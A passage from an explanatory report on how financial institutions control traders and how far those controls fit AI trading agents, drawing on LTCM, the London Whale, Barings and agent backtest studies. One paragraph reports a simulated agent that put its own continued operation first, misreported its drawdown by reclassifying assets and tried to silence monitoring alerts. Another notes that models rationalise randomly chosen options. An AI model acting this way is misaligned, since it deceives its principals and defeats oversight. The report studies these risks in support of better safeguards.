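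LTCM's leverage was a design failure if it was unreasonable given what the partners could have known in advance. They had warnings in 1987 and again in 1994, when prices that usually moved separately fell together. LTCM's strategy also relied on holding trades until the gaps closed, which it could only do while it had capital. Losses raise leverage. If a fund holds $125bn of assets on $5bn of capital and loses half the capital, its leverage goes from 25 to about 50. To return to 25, it would have to sell around $60bn of assets when few others want to buy them. A leverage limit that assumes a fund can sell easily is therefore least useful after large losses, when the fund most needs it.

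The high leverage can also be reasonably defended. It had earned investors more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. The partners had much of their own wealth in the fund, which suggests that they believed their risk estimates. Stulz's point that a single loss doesn't show whether a bet was bad also applies here.

If LTCM's leverage was too high, how much of the loss counts as a design failure depends on what level would have been reasonable. The fund lost about 3.5% of its assets. With the same capital and a leverage of 10, it would have lost about $1.6bn, so the excess leverage would account for about $2.7bn of the loss. At a leverage of 17, the excess would account for about $1.6bn. These figures assume that a smaller fund would have lost the same percentage, although it could probably have sold its positions more easily.

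The figure of 17 comes from a decision LTCM made at the end of 1997, when it returned about $2.7bn to its investors. If it had kept that money and held the same assets, its leverage would have been about 17. It would have lost the same number of dollars in 1998 but only about 60% of its capital, and it might have survived until the gaps narrowed. The formula for control loss counts dollars, so it would give the same result for both outcomes. That is a serious omission for a fund whose trades need time to pay off. LTCM's leverage was probably a design failure for this reason, though the evidence doesn't support a precise dollar figure.

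### The London Whale: a limit that depended on a forecast

A limit on VaR depends on a forecast, because VaR is a model's estimate. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had a VaR limit, but its estimate was faulty. The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of the CIO's traders, Bruno Iksil, built up positions so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. The portfolio lost about $6.2bn that year.

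The positions put the CIO over its VaR limit for four days in a row in January 2012 (Metrick 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*). On 30 January, the CIO switched to a new VaR model, which immediately appeared to halve its VaR. The bank soon discovered that it had implemented the new model incorrectly, and it went back to the old one.

One of the mistakes was in a spreadsheet formula that estimated how much credit markets moved. To express a change as a percentage, the formula should have divided it by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a value rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the movement is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halved every estimated movement. VaR is roughly proportional to these movements.

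The published figures fit this explanation only partly. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the bank first put the CIO's VaR for early 2012 at $67m, then restated it as $129m using the old method. But the figure for the same quarter of 2011 was $60m under both methods. A mistake that halves every estimate should have halved that one too. Either the spreadsheet mistake explains only part of the gap in 2012, or the bank didn't use the same spreadsheet to recalculate the 2011 figure.

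Halving the measured VaR has the same effect as doubling the limit. Suppose a mandate allows a VaR of $100m, and each $1bn of a position has a true VaR of $10m. The trader can hold $10bn. If a faulty model puts the VaR at $5m for each $1bn, the trader can hold $20bn and still appear to be within the limit. A supervisor who would have refused to raise the limit to $200m might approve a new model without noticing that it has the same effect.

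This was an operating failure, since the VaR limit existed but the model behind it didn't work as its designer intended. There was probably a design failure too, because the CIO could change how it measured risk just after breaching its limit, and nobody independent caught the mistake first. The CIO also had other limits, and breaches of those gave staff plenty of reasons to act while the new model was in use. A US Senate investigation counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

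To find the control loss, an investigator would need to know how large the portfolio would have been with a working VaR limit. As a first guess, if the limit had kept the portfolio at half its actual size and losses had been proportional to size, $3.1bn of the $6.2bn was prediction loss and $3.1bn was control loss. The control loss was probably more than half, though any exact division would be a guess. The portfolio was over its limit even before the model changed, so a working limit would have required the CIO to shrink it. Very large positions are also harder to sell, so a portfolio half the size might have lost much less than half as much. Reducing the positions in January would have cost some money, which would offset part of this difference.

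A correct VaR figure wouldn't have predicted the loss either. The $6.2bn was about 48 times the restated VaR of $129m. VaR covers a single day, and the CIO's losses built up over months in positions that it couldn't sell quickly. An accurate estimate would still have helped by limiting the size of those positions.

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation of problems to senior managers in early 2012 as "poor". The bank had an interest in placing the fault within one department, but its board also found gaps higher up. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, says a board committee recommended that directors receive more systematic reports on model approval and on how managers respond to serious limit breaches. In the same filing, the bank acknowledged that regulators might see the facts differently.

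### Two Sigma: a control failure that looked like a change of forecast

Two Sigma is a hedge fund firm that manages more than $60bn, largely with computer models that forecast prices. These models have parameters, numbers that determine how much weight each piece of information gets. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, the firm originally stored the code for its live models in a secure file that only its engineers could update. As the models needed more parameters, researchers began keeping some in a separate database, which they and other staff could edit without approval.

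Employees recognised the danger by March 2019. They warned senior managers, but the investment firm delayed effective safeguards, according to *builder of investment models deviates from blueprint*, a summary of the SEC's case by the law firm Carlton Fields. Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised parameter changes that affected 14 live models. Some clients lost about $165m, while others gained more than $400m.

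The SEC (2025) charged Two Sigma with breaching its duties to clients and, separately, with violating a rule that protects whistleblowers. The firm repaid the $165m and agreed to pay $90m in penalties. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Bloomberg Law, *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges*, 2025).

An altered parameter may not show up as a fault in the trades themselves. For example, a model might average two forecasts for a stock, a 2% rise based on the recent price trend and a 1% fall based on the company's accounts. If the approved parameter gives each forecast half the weight, the average is a rise of 0.5%, and the model buys. If someone cuts the weight on the trend to 20%, leaving 80% on the accounts, the average becomes a fall of 0.4%, and the model sells. Either order could pass every check on size and price. On an account statement, the sale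 looks like the result of an ordinary forecast, right or wrong. To find the control failure, an investigator has to compare the parameters in use with those that the firm approved.

As at Knight, the $165m would count as prediction loss under the formula if the firm meant researchers to be able to edit the database. The better comparison is with the secure file, which Two Sigma already had. If engineers alone could have changed the parameters, the 14 models would have kept their approved settings, so by this comparison both the $165m and the $400m result from a design failure. The objection about hindsight is much weaker here than for LTCM, because employees identified the weakness about two years before the changes began.

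This comparison is easier to make for software than for a human trader. If the firm has kept its old code, parameters and market data, an investigator can run the approved version over the same period and see which trades it would have made. A human trader can't repeat a decision from 2021 without being influenced by what they have learned since. The rerun is still an estimate, because different trades would have moved prices differently and the firm might have approved some changes if the employee had asked.

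As with other profitable breaches, the gains shouldn't cancel out the losses. In this case, each client is also a separate principal, so a client who lost money because of an unauthorised change gets no benefit from another client's gain.

The same thing could happen to an agent built on a language model, and there are more ways to cause it. Someone could alter its instructions, the version of the underlying model or the data it reads, and the agent would forecast differently without breaking a trading limit.

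### When the same estimate sizes the trade and sets the limit

These cases are famous and unusually well documented, so they can't show how often each kind of loss occurs. A loss with no forecast behind it, like Knight's, is probably uncommon, because most trading software is built to act on someone's view of prices or risk. At the other three firms, an estimate of price or risk was part of both the decision to trade and the dispute over what went wrong.

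Risk estimates are particularly hard to classify because firms use them both to size trades and to enforce limits. LTCM used them to size its trades, while JPMorgan used its VaR model to check whether the CIO had broken its limit. A trading agent that underestimates risk by half and sizes its position accordingly buys twice as much as it should, and the resulting loss comes from a wrong prediction. If the principal's limit relies on the same estimate, it also allows twice as much, and the extra loss comes from a failed control.

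A principal can reduce this danger with a second limit that uses no forecast, such as a cap on the total value of purchases and short sales. Knight's purchases exceeded its short sales by only $350m, about 5% of the $6.65bn total. A risk model that assumed the two sides would largely cancel out could have shown a small risk, but the full $6.65bn would have counted toward the cap. But a genuine hedge also counts as extra risk under such a cap. If a fund buys $100m of one bond and sells short $100m of a nearly identical one, $200m counts toward the cap, even though the two positions will usually offset each other.

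VaR can still be useful as a limit if the mandate names the model that measures it and the person who may change that model. Before a change takes effect, the principal can run the old and new models on the same positions. JPMorgan's later comparison of the two models gave $67m and $129m. A gap like that, seen before the change, would have given a reviewer good reason to keep the old model until someone could explain the difference.

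## What a trading record shows about forecasts and rule-keeping

Learning whether a trading agent can forecast prices takes a long time because much of each result is due to chance. An agent that wins 55% of its trades is hard to distinguish from one that wins 50%. Checking whether the agent kept a rule is much quicker. If the mandate caps a position at $5m, a single trade that brings the position to $12m is enough to establish a breach.

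### How long it takes to recognise a good forecaster

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is a strategy's average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats cash by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

To judge whether such a result could be luck, statisticians divide the average by its standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. If each year's return is independent and equally variable, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. The result of the division is the t-statistic:

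t = average return ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √years)

= (average return ÷ standard deviation) × √years

= Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with no skill produces a t-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 5% of the time, so researchers commonly use 1.96 as the threshold for evidence. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs (1.96 ÷ 0.5)², or about 15, years for its expected t to reach that threshold. Even then it has only an even chance of passing, because its measured t is as likely to fall below the expected value as above it.

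| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for an expected t of 1.96 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Measuring returns daily instead of yearly doesn't shorten the wait for enough evidence. It gives about 252 times as many observations, but each day's average return is smaller relative to its variation, and the two effects cancel. Making more independent bets does shorten the wait, because it raises the Sharpe ratio. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) gives the example of a high-frequency trading firm, which can collect enough evidence in months because it makes thousands of trades a day.

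Slower strategies can make money for years without their returns reaching statistical significance. Gencay tested a trend-following strategy on 39 exchange-traded funds and found that it returned 55% over nine years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49 and a t-statistic of only about 1.5. A portfolio with randomly chosen weights, included as a check, returned 23% over the same period.

An agent built on a language model may never accumulate a long record. Vendors update the models they host, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues note in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), so 15 years of results could come from dozens of models under one name. A principal will usually have to decide how much authority to give an agent long before its returns can establish its skill.

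A trading record provides evidence about rule-keeping faster than it does about forecasting skill. If an agent broke a limit on 1% of its trades, independently each time, a record of 300 trades would have a 95% chance of containing at least one breach. A clean record of that length therefore suggests a breach rate below about 1%, but only in the conditions the agent encountered. If the market was calm, the record reveals little about what the agent would do in a crash.

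### Testing a forecast of risk

A forecast of risk is easier to test than a forecast of returns, since each day's loss either exceeds value at risk (VaR) or doesn't. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks compare their daily losses with a one-day 99% VaR over the previous 12 months, or about 250 trading days. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions, which is 1% of 250 days.

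Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, where the supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone (called amber in the current rules), and the bank has to hold more capital because the multiplier on its capital requirement rises from 1.5 to between 1.70 and 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

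If days are independent, the probability that an accurate model has exactly k exceptions is:

P(k) = (number of ways to choose k days from 250) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

The probabilities of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so the test flags a sound model 10.8% of the time, or about one year in nine. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the corresponding probabilities for faulty models, whose VaR covers fewer days than it should.

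| Share of days VaR really covers | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still passes 44% of the time. Moving the cut-off doesn't solve this. If supervisors flagged only models with seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly flag 1.4% of sound models, but 37.5% of models with 97% coverage would pass. The Basel Committee therefore rejected a single threshold and created a middle zone in which the supervisor asks for more information.

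The test is much better at finding large mistakes. Suppose a model reports half the correct VaR, an error that JPMorgan's spreadsheet mistake could have caused. If daily returns follow a bell curve, losses would exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days, or 30 days a year. Five exceptions would typically occur within two months.

Banks also compare VaR with a hypothetical profit or loss, calculated as if the previous evening's positions had stayed unchanged. The larger of the two exception counts decides the zone. If the same test showed that a trading agent's actual losses exceeded VaR on eight days but its hypothetical losses did so on only two, the likely cause would be its trading during the day, not the VaR model. The Basel Committee also counts a day with a missing VaR or profit figure as an exception, which prevents a bank from improving its score by losing data. However, a loss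 just above VaR counts the same as one ten times as large.

### Four agents and 2,627 positions

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) tested rule-keeping directly in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*. They work for Hygentra, which develops AI trading agents, and examined four of the company's own agents from 12 February to 27 August 2026. The agents closed 2,627 positions, mostly in perpetual futures on cryptocurrencies. About 82% of the positions were simulated at live prices. The other 483 were real orders on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, all placed after 20 July.

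Each agent used an AI model whose prompt set out a strategy and risk rules. The model chose the asset, the direction, the stop and a profit target. Separate software, called the engine, carried out the entries and exits, so the model didn't have to decide whether to obey its stop once a position was open. The study is therefore better evidence about the combined system than about whether a language model would follow risk rules on its own.

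| Test | Standard for a pass | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses stay within stops | At least 95% of gross loss inside the stops; 95th-percentile loss at most 1.25 times the stop | 95.7% to 99.6% by agent; 1.02 to 1.14 times the stop | Pass |
| Stops stay stable | Median stop in volatile markets within 10% of its level in calm ones | Unchanged for three agents; 3.9% against 5.0% for Agent-2 | Partial |
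| Stops don't widen after losses | Median stop no wider after one or two losses than after a win | Unchanged for three agents; tighter for Agent-3 | Pass |
| Trading doesn't increase after losses | Share of trades that follow a loss within 2 points of the loss rate | Within 0.3 points for all four | Pass |
| At most five open positions | No run above five | 23 of 24 runs | Partial |

Losses before fees totaled 1,570.5 percentage points across all losing positions, and 97.5% of that total fell within the declared stops. The remaining 38.7 points were beyond the stops. For example, if a position with a 1% stop lost 1.2%, 1 point counted as within the stop and 0.2 points as beyond it.

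These figures are percentages of each position's price, not dollars, because Hygentra had no position size for about 89% of the records. If the overruns happened on the largest positions, the share of dollars lost outside the stops would be higher than 2.5%. The missing sizes also weaken the third test, because an agent could double its position after a loss, keep its stop at 1%, and still pass.

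The fourth test is nearly circular. If an agent held one position at a time, each trade would follow exactly one earlier trade, so the share of trades that followed a loss would match the loss rate no matter how quickly the agent traded after losing. Overlapping positions make this match less certain, but a better test would compare how long the agent waits to trade again after losses and after wins.

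Stable settings, which the second test treats as good discipline, can also be dangerous. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied agents run by their own firm, DX Research Group. Across 6,400 closed positions, most of them simulated, median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although prices were nearly six times as volatile in the latter. The share of positions that ended in forced liquidation was 0.7% in the calmest markets and 4.3% in the most volatile. Liquidated positions made up 3.2% of the total but 74% of gross loss. By contrast, Hygentra's Agent-2 received a partial verdict even though it had tightened its stops when markets became more volatile.

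### What the hit rates reveal

Agent-1 met the pass standard on all five tests and still lost money. To see how close it came to breaking even, compare its hit rate, the share of positions that made money, with the rate it needed. At break-even, average gains and losses cancel:

hit rate × average win = (1 − hit rate) × average loss

break-even hit rate = average loss ÷ (average win + average loss)

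Agent-1's average win was 1.14% and its average loss was 0.92%, so it needed to win about 44.6% of the time.

| Agent and strategy | Positions | Hit rate (95% interval) | Break-even rate | Average net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, momentum | 1,507 | 42.5% (40.1–45.0%) | 44.6% | −0.043% |
| Agent-2, reversal | 178 | 55.1% (47.7–62.2%) | 46.1% | +0.836% |
| Agent-3, breakout | 349 | 42.7% (37.6–47.9%) | 41.7% | +0.028% |
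| Agent-4, trend following | 593 | 50.8% (46.7–54.8%) | 48.0% | +0.062% |

Agent-1's interval includes its break-even rate, so even after 1,507 positions we can't tell from its hit rate whether the strategy loses slightly or breaks even. Only Agent-2 has an interval entirely above break-even, and that interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every position as independent. Agents held up to five positions at once. From May, each agent also ran in two parallel versions, and 31% of the second version's positions duplicated an asset and direction that the first already held.

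Barton and colleagues found that treating positions as independent made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same market moves. Applying that factor to Agent-2 would widen its interval to roughly 37–73%, which includes break-even. This is only a rough guide, because the factor comes from different agents. But Naja and colleagues reached a similar result when they grouped trades by day. The gap in average return between Agent-2 and Agent-1 had a p-value of 0.08, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

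Naja and colleagues conclude that profits tracked the difference between each agent's hit rate and its break-even rate. This is mostly arithmetic, because average return equals that difference multiplied by the sum of the average win and average loss. For Agent-1, −2.1% × 2.06% gives an average return of −0.043%. The finding doesn't explain why one agent won more often than another.

They also recalculated the results with every loss capped at its stop. Agent-1's average improved from −0.043% to −0.023%, so perfect stops wouldn't have made it profitable. The improvement implies that losses beyond the stops made up nearly half of its net loss, though only 4.3% of its gross loss. Control loss from its stops can't be more than that share of the net loss, and is probably less, because a poor fill alone doesn't count as control loss.

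### Profits from broken rules

Agent-2 performed best and was the only agent to exceed its limit of five positions. In one run it held more than five for 28 days, from 19 February to 18 March, and reached as many as seven. A working hard limit would have rejected the sixth position on the first day.

A more serious failure occurred in August. During an infrastructure change, a configuration flag switched off the engine's stops and profit targets from the 13th to the 25th. A human, not an agent, made this decision. Bitcoin rose more than 7% on two days in that period. Other processes, such as jobs that reconcile records with the exchange, closed 30 positions in place of the agents' normal exits.

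Agent-3's profit depended on such exits. The 323 positions that its engine closed lost 0.002% on average, while the 26 that closed in other ways, mostly during the outage, gained 0.40%. Without the affected trades, its returns sum to −4.7 percentage points instead of +9.9. An investor who saw only the total would have attributed gains from a control failure to the agent's strategy.

None of the five tests detected the outage. When the engine restarted, it recorded overdue stops at their declared levels, so a loss could count as within the stop even if the price had moved well past it. This may have raised the 97.5% figure, though the effect is probably small because few positions were involved. The outage appears in the exit reasons and the record of configuration changes, which a summary of returns would omit.

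Hygentra has a commercial interest in showing that its agents are disciplined, but it disclosed the breach and the outage and published the trade data so that others can repeat the tests. However, the results come from one company and one market cycle, in which Bitcoin fell 29% between May and June and then recovered. Bets on falling prices made up 76% of Agent-2's trades, so its profit may partly reflect that decline. The simulated positions also faced no real competition for orders, and the returns leave out funding costs, the regular payments between holders of perpetual futures. The study provides reasonable evidence that this system usually applied its stops in simulation, but very little evidence that any of the agents can forecast.

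### Picking the best of many backtests

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices, so a developer can test 15 years of trading in minutes. It doesn't remove the need to wait for live results, because the same speed lets the developer, or an agent, try hundreds of strategies and keep the best. This leads to overfitting, in which a strategy fits accidents of the past that won't recur.

If a developer tests 100 independent strategies with no skill, the highest t-statistic will be about 2.5 on average. Over five years, that corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 ÷ √5, or about 1.1, which would look impressive if the developer reported only that strategy.

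The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this search. It estimates the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce, given the number of strategies tried and how much their results varied. It then gives the probability that the best-performing strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above that threshold, allowing for the length of the test and for extreme returns. Researchers usually require a probability of at least 95%.

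Gencay had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 search for strategies in US stock data from 2017 to 2021. After 102 recorded trials, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. The strategy's ratio was above the 1.21 threshold for luck, but its deflated Sharpe ratio was 86%, short of the required 95%. Over the next four years, which the agent hadn't seen, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and returned 4.7%, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

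Most published research on language-model trading doesn't adjust results for the number of trials. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. Only 9% of those 75 made this adjustment for any result, and 51% deducted no trading costs. The median test covered 12 months. Among the 13 papers that stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0. Over a single year, that gives a t-statistic of about 2 before any correction for the number of trials. Zhang sells research tools in this field and used language models to classify the papers, but a script checked each supporting quotation against the original text.

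### Test data that the model has already read

Language models create a further problem for backtests, because their training text may describe what happened in the test period. A model asked to trade stocks in 2021 might have been trained on later articles about which companies did well that year. The backtest could then give a false result even if the developer tried only one strategy.

The deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't detect leakage of future information. Gencay deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns, and it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the first test period and 51.5 in the second. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 100%. The correction assumes that each strategy used only information available at the time, so developers have to prevent leakage separately.

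*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared five trading agents before and after the training cutoff of their underlying model, GPT-4o. It used six months of 2021 and six months of 2024 in which the market rose by about the same amount. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period. In a separate test, GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered more than 85% of questions about past prices and market events.

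Leakage may not explain the whole fall. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the two periods could have differed in ways other than the market's total return. *DatedGPT* (2026) found a smaller effect. A model trained only on text from before the test period reached a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, while a version that had seen later text reached 3.65, about 14% higher. The size of the bias seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

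Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model read transcripts of 2019 earnings calls and named COVID-19 as a risk, even when instructed to disregard later events. Hiding company names and dates isn't reliable either, because models can infer them from small clues.

Testing only on data from after the model's training cutoff is safer, but Zhang found that readers often can't check whether a paper did this. In 51 of the 75 trading tests, the test period either began before the cutoff or had an unclear relation to it, and 50 of those 51 used none of the controls he looked for. Vendors' stated cutoffs can also be wrong. Ren and colleagues cite tests of 2026 models whose knowledge ended three to six months before the stated date. That error is harmless if the backtest starts after the stated date, but knowledge that extended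 past the stated date into the test period would cause leakage.

A developer can also fix the model, prompt and strategy in advance and then run them on new prices without real money. Zhu and Cai point out that this test guards against hindsight but doesn't show what prices real orders would get. It is also slow. If a model's training data ended a year ago, only one year of clean data exists, and a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of nearly 2 over that year to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers can get longer clean tests by training separate models on text up to each past year, but the results apply to those models, not to the newer one a principal would use.

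## How institutions delegate capital to people, and how far software fits

A bank that hires a trader, like a principal with a new agent, must hand over money long before trading results can establish any skill. Banks therefore restrict what traders can do and have other people check their work.

### The safeguards around a human trader

| Safeguard | How it works | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
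| Written mandate | States which assets and strategies the trader may use | A trader hired to make one kind of bet makes another |
| Limits | Cap positions and losses | One mistake costs more than the firm can bear |
| Separation of trading from settlement | Traders agree deals, and a separate "back office" confirms them with the other side and moves the money | A trader hides real trades or invents false ones |
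| Independent valuation | Someone other than the trader prices the positions | A trader overstates the value of a losing position |
| Risk function with its own reporting line | Risk managers report to top management, not to the head of trading | A profitable desk overrules the people who check it |
| Internal audit | Staff from outside the business test its controls | Controls exist only on paper |
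| Compulsory leave | A colleague runs the positions while the trader is away, often for two weeks | A trader conceals something that needs daily attention |
| Pay and dismissal | The firm withholds bonuses, fires the trader or reports a crime | A trader gains from risks that others bear |

Human risk managers work under similar rules. Their mandate states which limits they may change, a second person approves exceptions, and auditors test their work. Their pay shouldn't depend on the profits of the traders they check.

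The safeguards also depend on each other. A position limit is useful only if the recorded position is accurate, and the trader's own record isn't enough to confirm its accuracy.

### Barings: one person in charge of trading and settlement

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson. His mandate was to profit from small price differences between the futures exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. (A futures contract fixes the price of a purchase or sale at a later date.) Each purchase on one exchange should have offset a sale on the other, so managers considered the work low-risk. *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1995), which summarises the official inquiry, describes how he instead spent two and a half years making unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and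 bonds.

Leeson ran both the trading and the back office for Barings in Singapore, so he could make a forbidden trade, alter the record of it and put the loss in a secret account. The hidden losses passed £20m by the end of 1993 and £200m by the end of 1994. They reached £827m on 27 February 1995, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927m. The whole group had about £350m of capital.

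Managers had several chances to find out:

- In August 1994, internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office. Barings didn't do it, as the UK's finance minister told Parliament (Hansard (1995) is the official record).
- Leeson's supposedly riskless trading at one point produced over 60% of the revenue of Barings's worldwide derivatives business, and nobody asked how.
- London sent Singapore money without checking the requests against any trading position. Managers believed they were lending over £300m to clients, who had put up only about £31m in collateral.
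- Details of the collateral that the exchanges demanded for the Singapore trades went to the group's securities company every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.
- A written warning, apparently from the Singapore exchange, asked about the secret account. Nobody else at the subsidiary could explain it while Leeson was away, according to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*.

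Leeson's forecasts were wrong, but he had no authority to bet on them, so nearly all of the £827m loss was a control loss. The missing separation of duties was a design failure, which the auditors found in time. If Barings had followed their advice and uncovered the secret account by the end of 1994, it would have lost a little over £200m, which its capital could have absorbed. About three quarters of the loss came in the first two months of 1995.

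### Société Générale: checks that relied on the trader's own entries

The French bank Société Générale separated trading from settlement but still lost €4.9bn in January 2008. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader on a desk with a risk limit of €125m, had built up a bet of €49bn, nearly 400 times that limit, on rising European share indices. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, explains how he hid it.

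Suppose a trader buys €1bn of index futures, then enters a fictitious sale of €1bn with a start date several weeks away. The bank's system subtracts one from the other and shows a position of zero. Banks normally confirm a trade with a delayed start only a few days before it starts, so the trader has time to cancel the fictitious sale and enter a new one. Kerviel entered 947 fictitious trades of this kind.

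He also had to hide profits, because a trader with no position can't earn billions. In March 2007 he recorded a fictitious purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a fictitious sale of the same number at €53. The resulting loss of €22.7m cancelled out part of a real gain.

Kerviel's manager checked that the desk stayed within its limit, but the check used the desk's net position, which included the false trades. A trader who cannot change a limit can still evade it by falsifying the figures used to check it. A software agent could evade a hard limit in the same way if it can write to the ledger that the limit relies on.

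The inspectors counted 74 alerts from control staff about Kerviel's trades, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. Staff mostly followed their procedures, which required them to clear up an anomaly but not to verify the trader's explanation. When they pressed him, he supported his answers with seven forged emails. The German exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice, and one of its questions was about purchases worth nearly €1.2bn within two hours. The head of the wider trading group raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times but never made him take it. For two and a half months in early 2007, Kerviel had no direct manager, and in March he approved his own main results.

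In January 2008, staff calculating the bank's capital requirement noticed eight enormous trades with one broker. Kerviel then said the counterparty was a different firm. On 19 January the bank called that firm and learned that the trades were fictitious. The check worked because the answer came from someone Kerviel couldn't influence.

Société Générale had an interest in blaming Kerviel alone, and its report found that none of his managers knew about his fictitious trades. The bank also found signs that an assistant may have helped him, but left the courts to decide whether the assistant had. The assistant worked in a separate department and was supposed to be the first to check Kerviel's trades, but he entered almost 15% of the fictitious ones himself.

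Pay gave Kerviel a reason to take risks. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) gives his bonus for 2006 as €60,000. For 2007, when his hidden bets earned €1.5bn, he asked for €600,000 and got €300,000. He had declared €25m of earnings from trading for the bank's own account, but only about €3m of that could have come from his permitted trades.

### The argument for treating an agent like an employee

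The case for applying these safeguards to software has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent acts with someone else's money.
2. Its principal can't see or judge each decision.
3. The safeguards around human traders address that situation.
4. Principals should therefore apply the same safeguards to agents.

Any software agent that controls capital acts with someone else's money, as an employee does, whether it follows fixed rules or uses a language model. But employees also have personal interests, and institutions design much of the delegation arrangement to limit the influence of those interests. Software has no personal financial interests, but a supplier that earns a fee on each trade profits when the agent trades too often.

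A principal can see a software agent's decisions more easily than it can judge them. Software can record every input and order, which gives the principal a far better view than Barings had of Leeson's trading. But if an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, a day's decisions take about 33 hours to review. If the algorithm is fixed, the principal can judge its rules in advance instead, although firms don't always know which rules are running, as when Knight Capital unknowingly ran retired code.

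If the agent is a language model, reading its explanation may not help either. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, let random sampling pick an option for two models and then asked them why they had chosen it. They gave reasons that fitted whichever option had come up. A human trader can also rationalise a decision afterwards, so in this respect the agent is no more transparent than an employee.

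Only some of the safeguards address the situation. Limits, separation of duties, independent valuation and audit restrict or reveal what a trader does, whatever the motive. They should work on software too, provided that it can't alter the records. Bonuses and dismissal work by changing what a person wants to do. Leave and periodic audits assume that concealment takes effort and that losses grow slowly enough for someone to find them. This supports borrowing the first group and finding substitutes for the rest. The borrowed safeguards may not be sufficient, though, because Barings and Société Générale had most of them in some form and still suffered large losses from unauthorized trading.

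### Where software differs from an employee

Human traders can face dismissal and prosecution. Leeson was sentenced to six and a half years in prison, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. His sentence didn't deter Kerviel a decade later, but two cases can't show how many other traders the threat restrained. An agent can't go to prison, and threatening to shut it down is a poor substitute. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes a simulated wealth-management agent that treated its own continued operation as its main objective. It reclassified assets so that its reported drawdown was 3.02%, below the 5% threshold, and then tried to silence the monitoring alerts. This suggests that a threat can give an agent a reason to conceal losses, as it can with a person. But it is a single transcript from a scenario designed to provoke such behaviour, so it doesn't show how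 often agents do this. The people who deploy the agent can still lose their jobs, and a later section covers who is accountable for the loss.

Trading software can build up unwanted positions much faster than a person can. Leeson hid losses for two and a half years, and Kerviel built his final €49bn position in 13 trading days. Knight Capital's software built up its unwanted positions in 45 minutes. One of Kerviel's methods worked because the bank checked certain accounting entries only at the end of each month. For software, a check made after the order may come too late to prevent any of the loss.

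*Identical copies.* Copies of one model may all make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas human traders usually judge differently from one another. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market with 400 agents copied from a few designs, and a single fake headline crashed the market in every run. Real markets contain many other traders who might buy when the copies sell, so the simulation is better evidence of how copies react together than of how likely a crash is.

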